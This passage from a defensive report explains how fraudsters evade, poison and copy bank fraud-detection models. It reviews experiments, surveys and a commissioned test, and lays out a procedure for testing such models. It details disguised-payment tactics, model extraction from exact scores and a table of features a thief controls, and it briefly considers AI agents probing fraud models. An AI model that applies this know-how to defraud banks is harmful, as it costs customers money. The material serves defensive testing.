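The attack lasted two months. The table shows the money taken under the greediest plan, with retraining every two weeks, before and after the researchers added their defence. A support vector machine separates fraudulent payments from genuine ones with a boundary, which is flat here.

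| Detector | Black-box | White-box | Black-box, with defence | White-box, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €62,549 | €279,612 | €54,517 | €210,141 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €871,092 | €36,243 | €360,892 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €488,120 | €151,071 | €374,888 |
| Random forest | €65,107 | €347,093 | €4,330 | €126,509 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €1,029,231 | €30,637 | €161,967 |
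| XGBoost | €264,530 | €468,046 | €0 | €146,059 |

When the thief lacked full knowledge of the detector, it eventually caught the thief on 53–91% of the victims' accounts, but often after several payments had passed. The surrogate rejected about nine in ten of the payments the thief considered. Of the payments the thief sent, 49–83% passed.

In the black-box attacks, the amount stolen grew by an average of 21–128% a week. Poisoning may have contributed to this growth, but the thief's plan raised the amounts each round regardless, and successful frauds also changed the victims' histories. Paladini and colleagues did not run the same attack on a detector that was never retrained, so their results don't show how much of the growth came from retraining.

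The small number of poisoned payments is another reason for caution. They made up 0.011–0.024% of all payments in the black-box and grey-box attacks. If that is a share of the whole newer dataset, it comes to about 55 to 115 payments, compared with nearly 4,900 frauds in that dataset. So few could still affect the model where it has few examples, as in the €400 case, but most of the extra money may have come from larger attempts and altered histories. The study is good evidence that attackers can profit from repeated evasion for two months, but weaker evidence that retraining increased their profit.

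Retraining every week gave much the same results as retraining every two weeks. The main exception was the white-box attack on the neural network, where the thief took €729,000–914,000 with weekly retraining and €461,000–555,000 with retraining every two weeks.

### What two theses add

*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2022), a master's thesis from the same university, found a much larger effect of retraining frequency. It gave the thief a stronger surrogate and control over more fields, including the payee's account and the internet address. In the white-box attacks, the thief took €5.6–11.3 million from Italian victims with weekly retraining and €1.0–2.7 million with retraining every two weeks.

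This still doesn't isolate the effect of poisoning, because the thief attacks again after each update. Weekly retraining gives about eight rounds in two months instead of four. If the amount grew by 50% a round, it would be about 3.4 times the original in the fourth round and 17 times in the eighth, even if the model learned nothing from the frauds. In the black-box attacks, the thief's advantage from weekly updates mostly disappeared. The thief took €1.66 million from the random forest with weekly updates and €1.53 million with updates every two weeks, but did slightly worse against XGBoost with weekly updates.

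The amounts are hard to believe. Ventura's detection rates imply that 11 of the 15 victims were Italian, so €11.3 million is more than €1 million each in eight weeks, while the average payment in the data was about €1,800. Few customers have €1 million to steal, and those who do would probably notice the theft.

*AdvBench* (Biarese, 2023), another thesis from the university, compared nine ways to choose the payments. In a decision-based attack, the attacker tries a candidate payment on the surrogate and uses the output to choose the next one. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker calculates which small changes to the features would lower the score fastest, as in the image-recognition method that Fok and colleagues used.

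Gradient-based attacks usually took far less money than decision-based attacks unless the thief knew everything about the detector. In the black-box test with the greedy plan, gradient-based attacks took €0.2–0.8 million from the random forest, while decision-based attacks took €2.5–3.8 million. But the detector caught almost none of the gradient-based attacks' payments. With full knowledge, the two types of attack took broadly similar amounts from the three models on which both could run. The one exception with partial knowledge was the medium plan against the neural network, where gradient-based attacks took €235,000–342,000 and decision-based attacks took €86,000–157,000.

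The surrogate may explain much of this. Gradient-based attacks need a model with a usable gradient, so the thief's surrogate was a neural network instead of XGBoost. According to Biarese, that network wrongly flagged genuine payments more than 13 times as often as the XGBoost surrogate did. The thief therefore probably discarded many payments that would have passed and kept only a few very safe ones. This means the experiment compares surrogates as well as attack methods.

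The two studies also rank the models differently. The random forest was among the hardest to steal from in the experiment by Paladini and colleagues, but in Biarese's black-box tests it lost millions while the neural network lost at most €233,000. Part of the reason is probably that Paladini and colleagues tuned their detectors to catch frauds even if that meant many false alarms, whereas Biarese gave false alarms more weight. A bank can't conclude from either study that random forests resist poisoning.

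### Training on disguised payments

Paladini and colleagues also tested a form of adversarial training that works before the thief's first payment. At each update, the bank takes random genuine payments and changes details that a thief would find hard to copy, such as the payee's account, the internet address and the session number. It leaves the amount and time alone, since a careful thief would make those look normal. It then calculates the altered payments' features and scores them with the model. Those that pass as genuine replace the originals in the training data, labelled as fraud, and the bank retrains the model.

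In the black-box tests, the defence reduced the amount stolen by 98–100% when the detector was XGBoost, 83–100% when it was the random forest and 45–82% when it was the neural network. The defence helped least with the active-learning system, where one attack stole 32% more (€61,491 instead of €46,622). When the thief knew both the detector and the defence, losses fell by 18–84%, but in almost every test all of the thief's payments still passed.

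The defence worked mainly by catching the first attempt. Thieves who got past it could still increase their payments. In one test on the support vector machine, the amount they stole each week grew faster than it had without the defence, although the total was 91% lower. A bank that adopts this method would still need another way to detect fraud that has already become part of a customer's history.

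It also raised false alarms by 13–83%, depending on the model. A detector that wrongly stops 50,000 of every million genuine payments would stop about 7,000 to 41,000 more. Two standard alternatives did worse. Searching the training data for unusual payments did not consistently help, because the poisoned payments looked ordinary. Adversarial training with the image-recognition method increased the average loss from the neural network by 13% in the black-box tests, while the researchers' method cut it by 57%.

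These gains may depend on the thief behaving as the bank expects. The defence trains the model to notice unfamiliar payees and connections, but Ventura's thief chooses both to match the victim's habits. Neither study tested that thief against this defence.

### Retraining, labels and review

The experiments assume that a payment that passes becomes a "genuine" training example within one or two weeks. With a two-month wait for labels, as in *SR-Fraud*, the first payments of a two-month attack would reach the training data only as the attack ended, so poisoning could hardly have contributed to the thefts. But with a longer wait, the bank also learns more slowly about new kinds of ordinary fraud.

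Waiting to retrain helps because it gives customers time to report fraudulent payments. In the Milan experiment they never do, even though the thief's average payment in the costliest black-box attack was roughly €3,100. If customers reported 115 poisoned payments as quickly as at Ant International (86% within 60 days), a bank that waited 60 days could correct about 99 labels before retraining, leaving 16 wrong. More labels would stay wrong if the thief kept the amounts small enough for customers to overlook.

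Paladini and colleagues also give recent payments more weight. Each payment's weight is *e*^(−*h*/4,380), where *h* is its age in hours, so a two-week-old payment has 93% of full weight and a year-old one 14%. This lets the model follow customers' changing habits, but it also gives recent poisoned data more weight than older, correctly labelled frauds.

The experiment assumes that analysts will protect a customer after a single flagged payment, which makes theft harder. But the detectors also flag 4–9% of genuine payments. The newer dataset has about 3,800 payments a day, so a 5% rate would produce about 190 false alarms daily. If staff could check only 1% of payments, as at Carminati and colleagues' partner bank, they would check 38 a day. The bank would have to raise its threshold for flagging payments, and more of the thief's payments would go undetected.

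*FAA Framework* recommends random sampling for finding new fraud patterns, and it could also uncover poisoned payments. If analysts examined a random 1% of unflagged payments, they would have about a 69% chance (1 − 0.99¹¹⁵) of picking at least one of 115 poisoned payments. They would still have to recognise it as fraud and search for others like it.

### Tampering by insiders and suppliers

The thief in the Milan experiments can't edit the bank's records and gets a wrong label only by sending a payment that passes. The experiments don't measure attacks by employees of the bank or its suppliers. A bribed analyst at Anna's bank could mark 50 confirmed frauds as genuine, and an engineer could remove a gang's accounts from the training data or replace the model file. A supplier's employee could add a backdoor before the bank receives the model.

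Banks already have security controls for such cases. They can limit who may change labels and training data, require a second person to approve changes, and keep logs that administrators can't edit. A digital signature on the model file lets the bank detect a replacement. Saved copies of the data and earlier models let the bank undo the damage. An ordinary penetration tester can check these controls by logging in as an analyst and trying to change a label, the threshold or the model.

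They don't stop the outsider's route, because a disguised payment arrives through the normal channel and nobody exceeds their access rights. They also give limited protection against a dishonest supplier. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the file since the supplier signed it, but not that the training data were clean. The bank can run each new version on a fixed set of payments whose labels its own staff have checked. This may reveal general damage, but it will miss a backdoor if none of the payments contains the trigger.

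Some fraudsters could influence labels without access to the bank's systems. If a thief controls Anna's phone, the thief may tell the analyst who calls about a suspicious transfer that it is genuine, and the analyst may record it as such. That label could do more harm than an unnoticed payment, because the bank believes a person has confirmed it. Contacting Anna through a channel the thief doesn't control would help.

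### Copying the model from its answers

A fraudster with stolen cards can't see the model's scores but can see what happens to each payment. An approval suggests a score below the threshold. A decline is harder to interpret, because the cause may be a low balance, a wrong code or a fixed rule. Reason codes can remove this doubt by separating "insufficient funds" from "suspected fraud". If the bank asks for an extra check, such as a one-time code, only when a score falls between two thresholds, the request shows that the score is in that range. A message that mentions a new payee reveals one of the model's features.

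Exact scores reveal far more. For a logistic regression with *d* features,

log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d.

The model has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, the weights *w* and the constant *b*, so a fraudster could calculate them all from the exact scores of *d* + 1 sufficiently different payments with known features. The logistic regression that Paladini and colleagues attacked had 32 features, so 33 scores would be enough in principle. A fraudster who saw only approvals and declines would need many more answers, because each one shows only which side of the threshold a payment is on.

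Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on copying tabular models, published in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They used 1,485 queries to copy a logistic regression trained on census data and 1,150 to copy a decision tree trained on German credit data. The online services they attacked returned confidence scores and accepted almost any input. Hiding the scores made copying harder but didn't prevent it.

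No published experiment seems to have copied a working bank fraud model from its approvals and declines. FRAUD-RLA comes closest, because its program learned from such decisions, but it didn't build a copy. In the Milan black-box and grey-box experiments, the attacker built surrogates without any decisions from the target, using data already obtained from the same bank. A fraudster with data that good may not need to extract the model from its decisions.

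Limits on attempts make extraction much harder. Suppose a fraudster needed only 1,150 answers, half of them were declines, and the bank blocked a card after each decline. The fraudster would use up 575 cards. At ten attempts a day, extraction would take 115 days, and a bank that retrains every month would have replaced the model at least three times by then. A limit per card does little against a gang with many cards, so the bank also needs limits per device, shop or network connection.

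Someone with direct access to the scoring service doesn't face these costs. If a supplier gives exact scores to its business customers, a fraudster could register as a customer and collect thousands of scores without losing a card. The supplier can return broad risk bands instead of exact scores, limit the number of requests and look for unusual sequences of requests. A penetration tester can check these measures.

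The Milan results roughly indicate how much a thief would gain from a perfect copy of the model. Under the greedy plan, the white-box thief took 1.8 to 5.3 times as much as the black-box thief, and the bank detected none of the payments. This range is an upper estimate of the gain from model extraction, because the white-box thief also knew the training data and the update schedule. Partial knowledge brought no consistent benefit, as in Carminati and colleagues' tests, although it raised the best result against the random forest from €65,107 to €105,473.

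## What surveys, commissioned tests and live fraud show

The experiments show what simulated thieves can do to a fraud model when researchers choose the thieves' data, knowledge and number of attempts. There is much less evidence on how many banks run similar tests on their own models, or on whether real criminals behave like the simulated ones. That evidence comes from surveys, companies that sell such tests, and fraud cases.

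### What financial firms have told surveyors

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regularly survey UK financial firms about AI. 118 firms, including 50 UK banks and 18 international ones, replied to the third survey, which the Bank of England published as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). A third of them used AI to detect fraud, and another 31% expected to start within three years. The share is probably higher among retail banks, because the respondents include insurers and fund managers, many of which handle few payments.

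The regulators asked firms how they monitor whether their models work. Of the firms using AI, 88% reported measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of stopped payments that are fraudulent) and recall (the share of frauds that the model catches). Many firms (72%) also reported "model robustness and stability". That answer comes closest to an adversarial test, but a firm could give it after checking only that performance stayed steady from month to month.

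The regulators also gave firms a list of 16 ways to govern AI and asked which they used. The three most common were a person accountable for AI (84%), a set of principles or guidelines (82%) and data governance (79%). Adversarial tests don't appear among the others in the published results. Still, 81% of firms called safety, security and robustness a constraint on their use of AI, though only 19% called it a large one.

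The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI, up from 75%. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions against a direct comparison because the respondents and the questions changed, and most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Generative AI makes up 56% of the reported systems, so averages across all systems are less informative about fraud models than they were in 2024.

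The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) that firms control AI more strictly before launch than afterwards. Many firms review a system and check its supplier before launch, but significantly fewer monitor it continuously, review it periodically or test whether it leaks information. This matters for a fraud model because thieves can react to it only once it is in use.

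Suppliers provide 39% of the reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms consider highly material. For systems built in-house, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for suppliers' systems. According to Legal 500, 81% of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for their most material systems from suppliers. A bank that accepts an assurance based on back-tests still doesn't know how the model handles disguised fraud.

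Neither law-firm summary mentions a question asking whether firms attack their own models. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that in October 2026 the FCA observed, from its supervisory work, that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve their uses of AI. This observation covers all kinds of AI, so it can't be used to estimate how many firms test their fraud models.

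*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey of 271 people who build AI systems in other industries and compares their working conditions with the attacks in academic papers. All the types of attack it considers could occur in practice, but researchers often assume that the attacker has information that is rarely available. This supports Lunghi and colleagues' complaint that fraudsters can rarely get the labelled payments a surrogate needs.

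None of these published results gives the share of banks that attack their own fraud models. Such tests could be routine at large banks that never publish them. The next survey could help by asking banks whether anyone tried to get invented frauds past their fraud model in the past year, and what share passed.

### A commissioned test of fraud models

At least one large company has paid for such a test. In an undated case study, the AI security company HiddenLayer describes how it attacked the fraud models of an unnamed financial services company with over 50 million users and more than 5 billion transactions a year. The client wanted to know how criminals could commit fraud on its platform without the models detecting it.

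HiddenLayer's testers looked for features that an attacker could influence and that strongly affected the models' output. They then took transactions that the models classified as fraudulent and changed as few features as possible until the models classified the transactions as legitimate. The client received a prioritized list of exploits that its data scientists and security staff could work through together.

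This tests the models' decisions, not only the servers that host them. But HiddenLayer doesn't report how many altered transactions and how many undisguised frauds passed, how many attempts its testers made, or how much they knew about the models. It also doesn't say whether the client retested the models after fixing them. The account is unverified, and HiddenLayer sells both the test and a monitoring product that it recommends as part of the solution.

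Aiming to change as few features as possible also has a weakness. Reducing Anna's payment from €1,900 to €380 changes at least three features (the amount, the 30-day total and the 30-day average), yet it takes the thief no effort. Lowering only the 30-day total is a single change, but no real payment could produce it. HiddenLayer may have allowed for this when it looked for features that attackers can influence, but the case study doesn't specify whether each altered record could have been a real transaction.

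HiddenLayer claims that the client became more secure without extra inconvenience for its users, but the case study gives no figure for false alarms. On 5 billion transactions a year, stopping another 0.01% of them would affect 500,000 transactions, so the client would need to measure any increase carefully.

The monitoring product checks the models' inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. It could detect someone who sends thousands of similar requests to a scoring service, but it would probably be less useful against a gang that sends one ordinary-looking payment from each of many accounts.

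The case study therefore shows that these tests are sold commercially and can cover fraud models. It doesn't show that the client's models were unusually weak, or that the test made them stronger. The client chose HiddenLayer partly for its expertise in both security and data science, a combination that the EU's rules for threat-led testers don't require.

### How criminals get payments through

Criminals have several established ways to make a stolen card or login more useful. The table describes them in general terms and shows how each could affect a fraud model.

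| Method | What criminals do | What the fraud model may see |
|---|---|---|
| Card testing | Make very small purchases to find out which stolen cards still work | A normal-looking small payment, followed by a larger one |
| Stolen device profiles | Buy a victim's login together with data about the victim's browser and device | A login that seems to come from the customer's usual device |
| Amounts below limits | Keep each payment below the amount that triggers an extra check | Several moderate payments instead of one large one |
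| Mule accounts | Send the money to accounts that belong to recruited or deceived people | A payee with an ordinary banking history |

Police cases show how organised some of this fraud is. In April 2023, an international police operation shut down Genesis Market, a website that sold stolen logins with the victims' browser "fingerprints". Buyers could use the fingerprints to make another computer look like the victim's. That year, Europol and its partners identified more than 10,000 money mules in a single operation.

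From card testing, a thief mainly learns whether a card works. The thief learns little about the fraud model, because most models would pass a €1 purchase whatever its other features. But a small payment also changes the customer's history. If a thief sends €1 from Anna's account to a new payee, the new-payee flag is off when the thief sends a larger amount to the same payee the next day. The thief may benefit without knowing that the flag exists.

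An amount just below a limit is similarly ambiguous. Banks publish some of their limits, so a thief can stay below them without studying the model. From the payment alone, a bank can't tell whether a thief chose €380 to lower the score, to get around a fixed rule or because it was all the money left in the account.

Mule accounts could weaken some of the features that look best in simulations, such as PixSim's count of payments the payee's account has settled. If a student used an account normally for three years and then agreed to receive stolen money, the account would have an ordinary number of settled payments. A bank that relied heavily on this feature might catch new mule accounts but miss established ones.

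These methods show that criminals try to look like ordinary customers, but not that they build surrogate models or search for the lowest fraud score. A bank usually can't tell from a payment how the thief chose it.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that academic research on attacks has drifted away from what attackers do. Many laboratory attacks rely on gradients, but the paper's team of industry and university researchers could not identify a real attacker who used gradients to fool a model, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

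The likely reason is the effort involved. A thief who can get money out by lowering the amount and using a money mule has little need for mathematics. Attackers also lack access to the model's parameters. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument for network intrusion detectors and adds that the detectors' features are closely connected and constrained. It describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks.

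Many supposed real-world attacks are also demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines well-known cases, mostly from a public collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics attacked a realistic or live system without malice, and it isn't clear who would want to carry out the attack for real. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker wants.

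The argument fits fraud models well in one respect. Gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost, accounted for 32% of AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, far more than any other type of model. Despite the name, these models have no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. Their scores change in steps, so slightly reducing a payment usually leaves the score unchanged unless the amount crosses a boundary. An attacker has to try different payments or build a surrogate of another kind, as Biarese's thief did.

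In another respect, fraud models are more exposed than the network detectors that much of this literature discusses. *A No-Defense Defense* points out that outsiders aren't meant to query an intrusion detector, whereas anyone with a card or an account gets some answer from a fraud model.

The absence of known cases is also weaker evidence for payments than for some other targets. If a criminal used gradients to change a malicious file, investigators might find odd traces in it. But a payment has an amount, a time and a payee, and €380 looks the same whether the thief calculated it or guessed it, so investigators would probably have to seize the thief's computer to find out.

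The test is still worth running even if thieves don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. This attacker follows much the same strategy as one with gradients, but mainly lacks a quick way to find the changes that matter most. A gang could therefore find the same weakness that a tester with full access finds in an hour, though it might take the gang months of failed payments.

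This suggests starting a test with the cheap methods criminals already use and recording how many attempts and how much money each one takes. A tester with full access to the model can then look for worse cases and check whether a simple search would find them too. The bank has an urgent problem if a tester can find a way to steal €5,000 in 20 ordinary attempts, but it has more time to fix the weakness if finding it requires the model's parameters.

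The test should also cover the system around the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that researchers usually attack a model on its own, whereas a real attacker has to get through the whole system. That makes a real attack harder, because a payment that passes the model can still fail a fixed rule or alarm the customer. The wider system can also make an attack easier, since *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds that attackers have methods other than misleading inputs. For example, a thief could persuade an analyst on the phone that a payment is genuine instead of trying to lower its fraud score.

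### The argument that live fraud is already the test

Criminals attack banks every day, so a fraud manager might reasonably ask why the bank should invent attacks of its own. Live fraud has several advantages over any laboratory test. Every attempt is known to be feasible because somebody actually sent the payment. The attackers have real budgets, stolen cards and mules, and there are far more of them than a bank could hire. They have to get past the bank's rules, analysts and customers as well as the model. The bank measures its losses in money and can retrain the model on the fraud it missed.

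This argument is strong for ordinary card fraud. Cardholders notice purchases they didn't make and want their money back, so they have good reason to report them. Nguyen and colleagues' figures suggest that most cases come to light fairly quickly. A bank can add a rule the day after it sees a new pattern, and a yearly test can't match that speed.

The argument depends on the bank finding out about the frauds it misses. Suppose the model catches a share *r* of all frauds, and customers report a share *u* of those it misses. If the bank confirms every fraud that the model catches, it will measure a catch rate of

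*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*u*).

This equals *r* only if customers report everything. Otherwise the model looks better than it is. The error can also grow when thieves improve their disguises, as in this invented example.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the model | 700 | 600 |
| Missed, then reported by customers | 240 | 120 |
| Missed and never reported | 60 | 280 |
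| True catch rate | 70% | 60% |
| Catch rate the bank measures | 74% | 83% |

Between January and June, thieves switched to smaller payments that customers were less likely to notice. The model got worse at catching fraud, but the bank's own figures showed an improvement.

Random checks would reveal the problem only slowly. If the 280 unreported frauds were spread among a million payments, analysts would have to check 10,000 payments to find about three. A tester who invents the frauds knows which payments are fraudulent and can count every miss.

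The bank also learns from live fraud only after someone has lost money. Suppose a gang takes €10,000 a day with a new method, and the bank retrains its model only on payments at least two months old, as with the comparison model in *SR-Fraud*. The gang will have taken about €600,000 before the bank can train the model on a correctly labelled example. Analysts may notice the fraud and add a rule much earlier, but they also need some reports first.

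Not all banks retrain and monitor their models as closely as the argument assumes, either. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by the software companies SAS and Microsoft and the research firm FT Longitude. Only 36% said their banks continuously retrain or update AI models, and 19% had real-time monitoring for drift, which means changes in the data or in the model's performance. The survey was mainly about credit and risk decisions, and SAS sells software for managing models. Some banks that retrain every month might also not call that "continuous". Fraud teams may well do better than these figures, but a bank should check how its own team works before relying on the argument.

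From live fraud, a bank learns only about methods that criminals are using now, however quickly it learns. Live fraud gives the best estimate of how often criminals use each method, but an adversarial test can measure how well the model catches a method that is still rare.

### Whether AI agents make probing cheaper

An AI agent could in principle send trial payments, record the results and decide what to try next. There seems to be no published case from 2026 of criminals using agents to probe a bank's fraud model this way.

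Regulators and banks have mostly discussed AI as a tool for finding flaws in software. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, the FCA published a review in September 2026 of how financial firms use, test and prepare for advanced AI models with cyber capabilities. Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of respondents to the 2026 UK survey expected such capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. These expectations concern computer security and provide little information about disguised payments.

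There is better evidence that criminals use AI to deceive people. UK reports of investment fraud that mentioned suspected AI rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26, according to ABC Money's *FCA warns a third of UK adults have seen AI investment promotions* (2026). The numbers are small, and because they depend on what victims suspected, some of the rise may come from greater awareness of AI. The FCA's examples are fake promotions with generated or altered video and audio.

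This kind of fraud can get past a model even if the fraudster never probes it. If a fake video persuades Anna to invest, she logs in on her own phone, at her usual time, and confirms the payment herself. Her device and login features are genuine, so the model has to rely on the amount, the payee and perhaps the way she uses the app. Anna may also insist to an analyst that the payment is real.

How much agents would save a thief who did want to probe the model depends on what the attempts cost. If the thief makes *n* attempts, each needing labour worth *L*, and the bank blocks a share *b* of them along with a card worth *K*, the total cost is

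*n*(*L* + *bK*).

In the early stage of the FRAUD-RLA experiment, the neural network blocked about 20% of 300 attempts and the random forest blocked 76%. Suppose, with invented prices, that each attempt takes €2 of labour and each blocked attempt uses up a €15 stolen card. The thief would then spend €1,500 against the neural network (€600 on labour and €900 on cards) and €4,020 against the random forest. An agent that reduced labour to €0.10 an attempt would cut the total by 38%, to €930, against the neural network and by 14%, to €3,450, against the random forest.

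Cheaper labour therefore helps the thief least when the bank blocks most attempts and the thief loses a card with each block. Agents would matter more when failed attempts cost almost nothing, as with a scoring service that returns a score to any registered customer. They could also help a gang coordinate payments from many accounts so that no single account looks unusual. These are inferences from costs, and real prices could change them.

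Honest customers may start using agents too. Legal 500 reports that several firms applying to the FCA's AI testing programmes have pilots for payments by AI agents. If Anna's own agent starts paying her bills at 3 a.m., the hour of a payment will become a weaker sign of fraud, and a thief's automated payments will stand out less.

### Where field and laboratory evidence agree and clash

Both kinds of evidence suggest that a thief can succeed without detailed knowledge of the model. In Carminati and colleagues' experiments, knowing how the bank calculated its features barely improved the attacker's results, and established criminal methods require no such knowledge. Both also suggest that thieves target the customer's history. Simulated thieves used it to choose amounts and times, while real ones buy device profiles that make their logins look familiar.

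Paladini and colleagues' defence may work less well outside the laboratory, because thieves can buy a victim's device profile and may be able to use its browser data to copy some of the connection details the defence relies on. Ventura's simulated thief may therefore be closer to a well-equipped criminal.

Other laboratory assumptions favour the thief, such as that customers never complain and that the thief has access to a large set of bank payments. Real criminals seem to manage with simpler tools. There is no field evidence of a wave of gangs training surrogate models, though such gangs would be hard to recognise.

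The two also seem to differ on how serious the problem is, but both can be right. Carminati and colleagues' random forest missed about 4% of undisguised frauds and 60% of disguised ones. A bank can miss far less than 60% of its fraud without contradicting that result, because its overall miss rate depends on how many of its frauds are disguised. If a share *q* of all frauds is disguised this well, the model misses 4% + 56% × *q* of the total. A bank that misses 10% of fraud would fit the laboratory result if about 11% of its frauds were disguised. If half of them were, the same model would miss 32%.

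## How to test a fraud model, step by step

Anna's bank can measure how often a disguised payment would get past its model by attacking a copy of its payment system, where no customer loses money. It can't work this out from published experiments or its own fraud losses. Testers first attack the model alone, then repeat the attacks with the bank's rules and analysts in place.

### Public guides to testing models

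NIST offers a vocabulary for such a test, MITRE a collection of past cases, and OWASP a procedure. None of them concentrates on payments.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is most useful for describing the attacker. The capabilities it lists include querying the model and controlling its inputs, training data, source code or the model itself. A thief with Anna's login can query the model by sending payments and controls part of each input, while an engineer at the bank might control the source code as well. Each attack has a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.031 for model extraction, which makes it easier to compare reports from different testers. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the page where the index of these numbers begins, so testers should check for corrections before citing them. The taxonomy has little on tabular data (rows and columns, like payment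 records) beyond references to earlier studies.

MITRE's ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. In the cases Vassilev and colleagues cite from it, researchers demonstrated attacks on malware detectors, network-traffic detectors and an email filter. To attack the email filter, they trained a stand-in model and used what they learned from it against the real system. Someone testing a fraud model can follow the same steps but has to work out separately which changes a thief could make to a payment.

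OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, runs two relevant projects. One is the AI Testing Guide, a catalogue of tests. According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, version 1.0 came out in November 2025 and covers applications, models, data and infrastructure. Four of the 32 tests fit a fraud model closely: evasion (AITG-MOD-01), poisoned training sets (AITG-MOD-03), model extraction (AITG-APP-09) and resource exhaustion (AITG-INF-02). Many of the others are for systems that generate text. A bank can use the codes to tell a contractor which tests it wants.

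The other project, the AI Exchange, has a fuller procedure for evasion. OWASP's *AI security testing* includes fraud detection among its examples of systems to test and reviews open-source tools. It lists the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as suitable for tabular data and tree-based models such as XGBoost, and Foolbox as suitable for text and images but not tabular data. Even with the right tool, a tester usually has to write extra code to turn altered numbers back into payments a thief could send.

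### The steps

| Step | Inputs | Output | Mistake that would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority | Systems, dates, testers, spending limit | Signed permission with stop conditions | Leaving out a system or supplier that the test affects |
| 2. Replay copy | Model, feature calculations, rules, past payments, test accounts | A copy that reproduces live scores | Failing to update the history after each test payment |
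| 3. System map | Program code, logs, interviews with staff | The path of each field from payment to decision and label | Relying on outdated documents |
| 4. Control table | System map, known criminal methods | A list of what a thief can set, influence or not touch | Treating a feature as changeable when no thief could change it |
| 5. Baseline | Known frauds and genuine payments from outside the training data | Frauds caught and false alarms before any disguise | Including frauds on which the model trained |
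| 6. Evasion | Frauds caught in step 5, control table, limit on accounts | Disguised payments that pass, and the effort they took | Giving testers information that the imagined thief lacks |
| 7. Poisoning | Copy of the training data, retraining program | The effect of mislabelled frauds on later scores | Having no comparison model trained without those frauds |
| 8. Leakage | Every response that an outsider can see | What each response reveals | Using internal logs to interpret the responses |
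| 9. Failure checks | List of services that scoring depends on | The bank's decision when each service fails | Using different fallback settings from the live system |
| 10. Whole system | Disguised payments, live rules, a realistic queue of cases | Share that gets through, and time to detection | Letting analysts know which cases are tests |

### Permission and a safe copy

The testers need permission for each system in the test, including a supplier's, from someone entitled to give it. In the signed document, the bank names the testers, the dates, the accounts they may use, the most money they may move and the people who can halt the test at any hour. Without this document, an analyst who spots the test might freeze the accounts or report the testers to the police.

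The testers stop at once if a test payment reaches a real customer, if the test delays a genuine payment, or if test records turn up in the data for the next live model. They also stop if they find that criminals are already using a weakness, because the fraud team needs to know the same day.

The replay copy runs the same model version, feature calculations, threshold and rules as the live system but can't move money. It has its own clock, so testers can run a week of payments in minutes and still get correct hourly and daily totals. To check the copy, they can send 10,000 recent payments through it and compare its scores with those in the live logs. If the scores differ by more than rounding error, the testers have to find out why before they go on.

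The test accounts need believable histories. If every account is only a week old, the model may flag the payments for that reason, making the disguise seem weaker than it is. The bank can copy real customers' histories and replace the names and account numbers, but should still protect these records as personal data. The copies should include customers who rarely make payments. Carminati and colleagues left out victims with fewer than five transactions, so their results don't cover such customers.

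Testers may later want to confirm a result on the live system with a few small transfers between accounts that the bank controls. They should record these transfers in a separate list, not in a field that the model reads. Staff can then use the list to remove the transfers from the histories and the training data.

Criminals could use the list of payments that pass the model to steal from the bank, so the testers should encrypt it and restrict who can open it. They should also delete their surrogate models and copied data when the bank no longer needs them for a retest.

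### What the thief can control

To draw the map, the testers follow one payment through the system and note where each feature comes from, when it updates and what value it takes if data are missing. If a bank treats a payee as new only until the first payment goes through, rather than for a week, a thief could send €1 first so that the payee no longer counts as new.

The testers use the map to make a table of what a thief can do to each feature. Lunghi and colleagues separate the features a fraudster controls from those the fraudster only knows, and it helps to record both. This table is for a thief who has Anna's login.

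| Feature | Control | Can the thief see it? | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Set | Yes | Anna's balance and payment limits |
| Time of payment | Set | Yes | The login may stop working |
| Number of payments that day | Influence | Usually, in the banking app | The thief can add payments but not remove them |
| Totals and averages | Influence | Only by knowing the history and the formula | Anna's own payments change them too |
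| Payee | Influence | Yes | The thief must be able to collect the money |
| New-payee flag | Influence | Can often guess it | Depends on when the bank switches it off |
| New-device flag | Influence | Can often guess it | Needs Anna's device or a convincing imitation |
| Internet address | Influence | Yes | A matching country is easier to get than Anna's own address |
| Anna's earlier payments | Not touch | Often, in the banking app | None of them can be undone |
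| Age of Anna's bank account | Not touch | Perhaps | Fixed |

Control over the device depends on the type of theft, as in the two fraud schemes that Carminati and colleagues simulated. A thief who has stolen only the login details connects from their own device. If malware hijacks a transfer that Anna is making, the connection comes from her device, and the new-device flag stays off. The testers should therefore make a separate table for each type of theft.

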